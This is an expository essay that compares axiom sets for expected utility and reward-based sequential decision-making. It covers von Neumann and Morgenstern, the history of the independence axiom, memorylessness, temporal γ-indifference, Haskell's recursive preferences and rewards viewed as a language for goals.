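On any fixed set of lotteries, Pitis's four axioms allow exactly the same preferences as the usual list of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Asymmetry and negative transitivity of strict preference are equivalent to completeness and transitivity of weak preference, and the different forms of independence and continuity are equivalent once the other axioms hold. Such axiom sets still differ in the relation they start from and in the assumptions built into their notation. The most important difference is in the objects they compare, because the same four conditions rule out more preferences over some objects than over others.

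### The axioms of 1944

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a collection of "utilities" such as u, v and w, which are not yet numbers. They assumed a relation u > v and an operation that combines two utilities with a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Their axioms come in three groups.

1. Ordering:
   - Exactly one of u = v, u > v and v > u holds.
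   - If u > v and v > w, then u > w.
2. Ordering and combining:
   - If v > u, then αu + (1−α)v > u.
   - If u > v, then u > αu + (1−α)v.
   - If v > w > u, then w > αu + (1−α)v for some α.
   - If u > w > v, then αu + (1−α)v > w for some α.
3. Algebra of combining:
   - αu + (1−α)v = (1−α)v + αu.
   - α(βu + (1−β)v) + (1−α)v = αβu + (1−αβ)v.

They added a proof that these axioms yield numerical utilities in the second edition, in 1947.

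Much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's set is close to Pitis's. Their preference relation is strict, and their ordering axioms imply asymmetry and negative transitivity. The last two conditions in their second group are his continuity axiom. Their algebra of combining has no counterpart in his set, because his notation for lotteries automatically multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. They thought the last equation in that algebra was probably the critical axiom, since a taste for gambling itself could exist only if that equation failed.

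None of the listed conditions looks like independence. The first two in the second group require a mixture to rank between its two parts, but they don't involve a third lottery mixed into both sides of a comparison.

### The missing independence axiom

Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), explain how von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave independence implicit. We can read each "utility" in those axioms as an indifference class, a set of all the lotteries that are equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied mixing to these classes and not to single lotteries. They argued that if we can combine events with probabilities, we must be able to combine the utilities of those events in the same way.

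They compared this to physical quantities such as mass. The mass of two joined objects doesn't change if we replace one of them with another object of the same mass, and physicists have established this by experiment. The corresponding claim about lotteries is that if P ~ P′, then

αP + (1−α)Q ~ αP′ + (1−α)Q.

Without this claim, the mixture of two classes is not well defined, because the result would depend on which members we picked. But the claim is itself a form of independence, and Fishburn and Wakker note that experiments on choice have not supported it in the way that experiments on mass support the physical version.

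We can see what it contributes by deriving Pitis's independence axiom from the 1944 list. Suppose u > v, and mix both with w.

- If w lies between u and v, the mixture with u is better than w and the mixture with v is worse than w, so the mixture with u is better.
- If w is worse than both, then v equals some mixture βu + (1−β)w. Substituting this for v turns αv + (1−α)w into αβu + (1−αβ)w. That gives u less weight than αu + (1−α)w does, so it is worse.
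- If w is better than both, u equals a mixture of w and v, and the same reasoning applies.

The stated conditions are enough when w lies between the other two. The other cases need the substitution, which is valid for classes because v and the mixture are the same class, but requires an axiom for distinct lotteries that are ranked equally.

A numerical rule shows what can happen without one. Suppose the prizes are $500 million, $100 million and nothing, with probabilities a, b and c, and an agent ranks lotteries by

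(a + 0.9b) / (a + b + 10c).

Any mixture of two lotteries scores between them, so this ranking meets all the printed conditions if we apply them to single lotteries and read "=" in the ordering axiom as a tie. A sure $100 million scores 0.9, and a 98 percent chance of $500 million scores 0.83. If we mix each with a 99 percent chance of nothing, we get a 1 percent chance of $100 million, which scores 0.00091, and a 0.98 percent chance of $500 million, which scores 0.00099. The preference reverses, as in one of Allais's examples. In 1983, Soo Hong Chew and Fishburn separately developed models of this kind, known as betweenness models, as alternatives to expected utility.

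Economists took several years to understand this. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that conditions like betweenness were enough for expected utility. Norman Dalkey explained in 1949 that the 1944 theory needed a further axiom if utilities are indifference classes, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed to have invented it.

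Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter in 1950 that betweenness was too weak. Savage persuaded Samuelson that independence was a reasonable demand, at first with an argument about making book against people who violate it. Samuelson was later more convinced by the argument that the branches of a lottery exclude one another and so cannot complement one another. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in terms of indifference classes. A year later, in the preface to their third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that their original discussion had covered the substance of the "Samuelson-Malinvaud" axiom. Some later writers credited Samuelson with inventing the axiom, perhaps because an editorial note in *Econometrica* had done so.

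### How the strict form reached Pitis

Marschak and Nash stated independence for ties, while Herman Rubin, in a 1949 working paper, used the two-way form with weak preference that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also uses. The strict form came later, and in 1967 Niels Erik Jensen combined it with a continuity axiom in what Fishburn and Wakker call the most popular version of the theorem today. Fishburn adopted this approach in 1970, as did Kreps in 1988.

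Kreps needs only three axioms because he defines a preference relation as one that is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Pitis lists the two properties separately. His other changes to Kreps's theorem concern what the lotteries are about.

### Finite trajectories and memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, chose different objects. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite trajectories, where each step, or transition, consists of a state, an action and the next state. They start from weak preference and the usual four axioms. (Their independence axiom as printed contains a slip. It covers the case where the third lottery has probability 1, so both sides are the same lottery and the agent must be indifferent between everything. Excluding that case repairs it.)

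They add one axiom about time, called memorylessness. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in s. Then "τ, followed by L" is at least as good as "τ, followed by M" exactly when L is at least as good as M.

Suppose someone travels to a city by train or by bus and then sees a film or a concert. If they prefer the film when they are already in the city, the axiom requires them to prefer "train, then film" to "train, then concert", and likewise for the bus. It doesn't determine how "train, then concert" compares with "bus, then film".

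Since putting a transition t in front of every continuation leaves their ranking unchanged, a reward follows by the same step as in Pitis's proof:

u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Here r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier with no upper limit. A designer therefore specifies two numbers for each transition instead of one for each trajectory.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler than Pitis's, which they count as two added axioms and an assumption. It is simpler, but by less than this count suggests, because memorylessness combines Markov preference with a form of dynamic consistency. The axiom on unrealisable actions is unnecessary, since trajectories contain no instructions for situations that never arise. But an agent that never stops produces infinite trajectories, and the four axioms here apply only to finite ones. To prove that some optimal policy needs no memory,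 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as a limit and assume that every policy has a well-defined value. Pitis uses horizon continuity for this purpose.

They also treat the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, as a single outcome with utility 0, whatever state the agent is in. This fixes the zero of the utility scale, so the rewards are determined except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number. Pitis's prospects go on forever, so they have no natural zero, and shifting his utility scale also changes his rewards. Fixing the zero requires assuming that being in one state with nothing to follow is exactly as good as being in any other state with nothing to follow.

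#### Discounts that depend on where the agent lands

The multiplier m depends on both the action and the next state, while Pitis's Γ doesn't depend on the next state. In the earlier example, states X and Y are equally likely. Policy Π is worth 10 from X and 0 from Y, and policy Ω is worth 4 and 5, so just after the action Π has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Suppose that there are no rewards and that the multiplier is 0.5 for the transition to X and 1 for the transition to Y. Before the action, Π is then worth ½ × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which is less than Ω's ½ × 0.5 × 4 + ½ × 5 = 3.5.

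The ranking reverses, which violates Pitis's dynamic consistency. Memorylessness allows the reversal because that axiom covers only comparisons of continuations from a known state. The two recursions therefore fit different preferences, although they look alike.

#### Stronger axioms

A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. They show that one can replace it with memorylessness and a condition on coin tosses. Suppose a day can have a good or a bad morning and a good or a bad evening. The agent must be indifferent between these gambles:

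- an even chance of good, then good, or bad, then bad;
- an even chance of good, then bad, or bad, then good.

Someone who particularly wants to avoid an entirely bad day would violate this condition. Ordinary discounting still fits a plain sum if we build it into the process, since a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 percent chance of stopping after each step.

Their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, suits goals where only the final state matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Under this axiom, each state s has a number φ(s), and a trajectory from s to s′ has utility φ(s′) − φ(s).

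### Temporal γ-indifference

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* applies the four axioms to distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. These axioms alone already yield a reward, if the reward may depend on the whole history. We can define the reward for a step t after history h as the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h, t) − u(h).

The intermediate utilities cancel when we add these rewards up, so the total is the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one.

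Suppose someone wants exactly one cup of coffee, and values no cups at 0, one cup at 5 and two cups at 1. The first cup gets a reward of 5 and the second gets −4, which add up to 1. This works for any utilities, so we learn nothing about the preferences from the existence of such a reward. The reward may also be useless in practice, since an agent generally needs a perfect memory to compute it.

A Markov reward depends only on the current observation and action. If drinking a cup always looks the same, it must earn 5 each time, and two cups are worth 5 + 5γ. No discount between 0 and 1 makes that equal to 1. To exclude such cases, the paper adds a fifth axiom. For every step t and all distributions over histories A and B,

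1/(1+γ) (t, A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t, B) + γ/(1+γ) A,

where γ = γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that belongs to the step.

The formula expresses a claim about differences in utility without using utilities. We want the gap between "t, then A" and "t, then B" to be γ times the gap between A and B:

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(t, A) + γu(B) = u(t, B) + γu(A). Dividing by 1 + γ turns the coefficients on each side into probabilities, so each side becomes the expected utility of a lottery.

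For example, let t have a reward of 5 and a discount of 0.5, and let A be worth 20 and B worth 6. Then "t, then A" is worth 15 and "t, then B" is worth 8. The probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓:

- ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 6 = 12
- ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 20 = 12

With γ = 1, both probabilities are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a holiday or an ordinary week, and a dull meeting has to come before one of the two. The axiom then requires the person to be indifferent about which one the meeting comes before.

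With this axiom, u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The reward r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. If taking a step once has utility 4 and taking it twice has utility 7, then 7 = 4 + 4γ, so γ is 0.75. An algorithm in the paper's appendix uses such comparisons of single and repeated steps to recover rewards and discounts. A step with no reward requires a different comparison, because repeating it has utility 0 whatever its discount.

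#### How it relates to memorylessness and to Pitis's axioms

The paper states that if γ can be any non-negative number, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness, given the other four axioms. The proof assumes that γ is positive, and the claim fails at zero. If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all continuations after t, even if it has preferences between them beforehand. Memorylessness rules this out, so temporal γ-indifference is more permissive in that it lets a step end an episode.

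In another respect it is stricter, because it excludes discounts above 1. The paper writes this limit into the axiom by letting γ range only from 0 to 1, rather than deriving it from more basic conditions. A designer who accepts Pitis's argument for an occasional discount of 1.2 would reject this axiom but could keep memorylessness.

For endless behaviour, the paper treats one policy as at least as good as another if the first policy's histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. This covers objectives that horizon continuity excludes. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 100 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the first policy is ahead from step 101 on, so it is better, as its higher long-run average suggests. An agent that used the long-run average as its utility would violate horizon continuity, because following a policy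 for n steps before switching doesn't affect the average, however large n is.

The rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose one policy's running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and another's are 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Each is ahead at every other step, so neither is weakly preferred to the other, even though the preferences over finite histories are complete. Pitis applies his axioms directly to endless prospects, so his agents rank every pair.

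### An answer to the objection against trajectories

Pitis objected that a trajectory doesn't show whether we should judge it by what happened or by what could have happened. Someone who starts from trajectories can answer that the axioms concern lotteries over them. A single trajectory is treated as a lottery that yields it for certain, so nothing else could have happened. Risk comes in when we evaluate a policy, because a policy produces a lottery over several trajectories.

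In the hiking example, taking the shortcut and waiting after a fall becomes a lottery over two trajectories, which is worth −2.8, as before. This removes the ambiguity but builds in a view about risk. A policy is now only a lottery over the trajectories it might produce, so independence requires the agent to average over the environment's randomness. With Pitis's objects, "take the shortcut and wait after a fall" is a single item, and the four axioms would allow it any utility, such as −50. The same axioms are therefore more demanding when they apply to trajectories.

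Pitis raises a separate objection with a chess example in which one move repeats forever. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid most of this objection by including only trajectories with positive probability in the process at hand. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* includes every finite sequence of observations and actions, because it treats goals as prior to any environment. The agent can then take the same goal into a new environment and work out how to pursue it there. But the agent must also rank histories that may never occur in any environment it meets.

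### Preferences without mixtures

Haskell changes the axioms as well as the objects of preference. His agent ranks pairs of a history and a consumption plan. The plan sets an amount to consume now and a further plan for each possible next state. Independence is not among the axioms because these pairs are not lotteries and have no mixing operation. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous in consumption, including past consumption, whereas Pitis's continuity axiom concerns probabilities.

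Assuming dynamic consistency and some further conditions, Haskell derives a two-step recursion. One function reduces the uncertain utility of the next period to a single value, and another combines that value with today's consumption. Both can depend on history, so high past consumption can change how much the agent enjoys a given amount today. Using a reward and a discount is the special case in which the first step is an average and the second is a weighted sum. The general form allows attitudes that expected utility excludes, such as the preference for early or late news that Kreps and Porteus described.

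| Axiom set | Objects compared | Primitive relation | Axiom about time | Reward and discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Utilities, read as indifference classes | Strict preference | None | None |
| Pitis (2019) | Lotteries over prospects | Strict preference | Dynamic consistency, with horizon continuity for the long run | R(s, a) and Γ(s, a), with Γ above 0 and sometimes above 1 |
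| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Weak preference | Memorylessness | r and m for each transition, with m above 0 and sometimes above 1 |
| *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* | Distributions over finite histories | Weak preference | Temporal γ-indifference | r and γ for each observation and action, with γ from 0 to 1 |
| Haskell | Histories paired with consumption plans | Weak preference | Dynamic consistency, state by state | A general recursion, with no separate reward or discount |

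### Rewards as a language for preferences

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to sentences and preferences to their meanings. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. On this view, an axiom set describes which meanings a given language of rewards can express.

A "set of acceptable policies", for instance, divides the policies that pick one action per state into good and bad ones. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. In the second state, the agent should prefer action 2 if it took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. Memorylessness requires the same preference in both cases, so no Markov reward expresses this goal.

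Abel and Ho overstate the general result when they say that every finite process has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In a process with a single state, we can always express the set by giving acceptable actions a reward of 1 and all others 0.

Rewards are also easier to combine than behaviour. In one of their examples, a rat has two goals. One is to reach a large cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to reach the large cheese and a small pink one. The best routes for the two goals detour in opposite directions. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If we combine the goals before planning, the rat collects all three. Pitis's result on combining agents limits this method, because adding the rewards of two goals preserves dynamic consistency in general only if both goals have the same discount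 rate.
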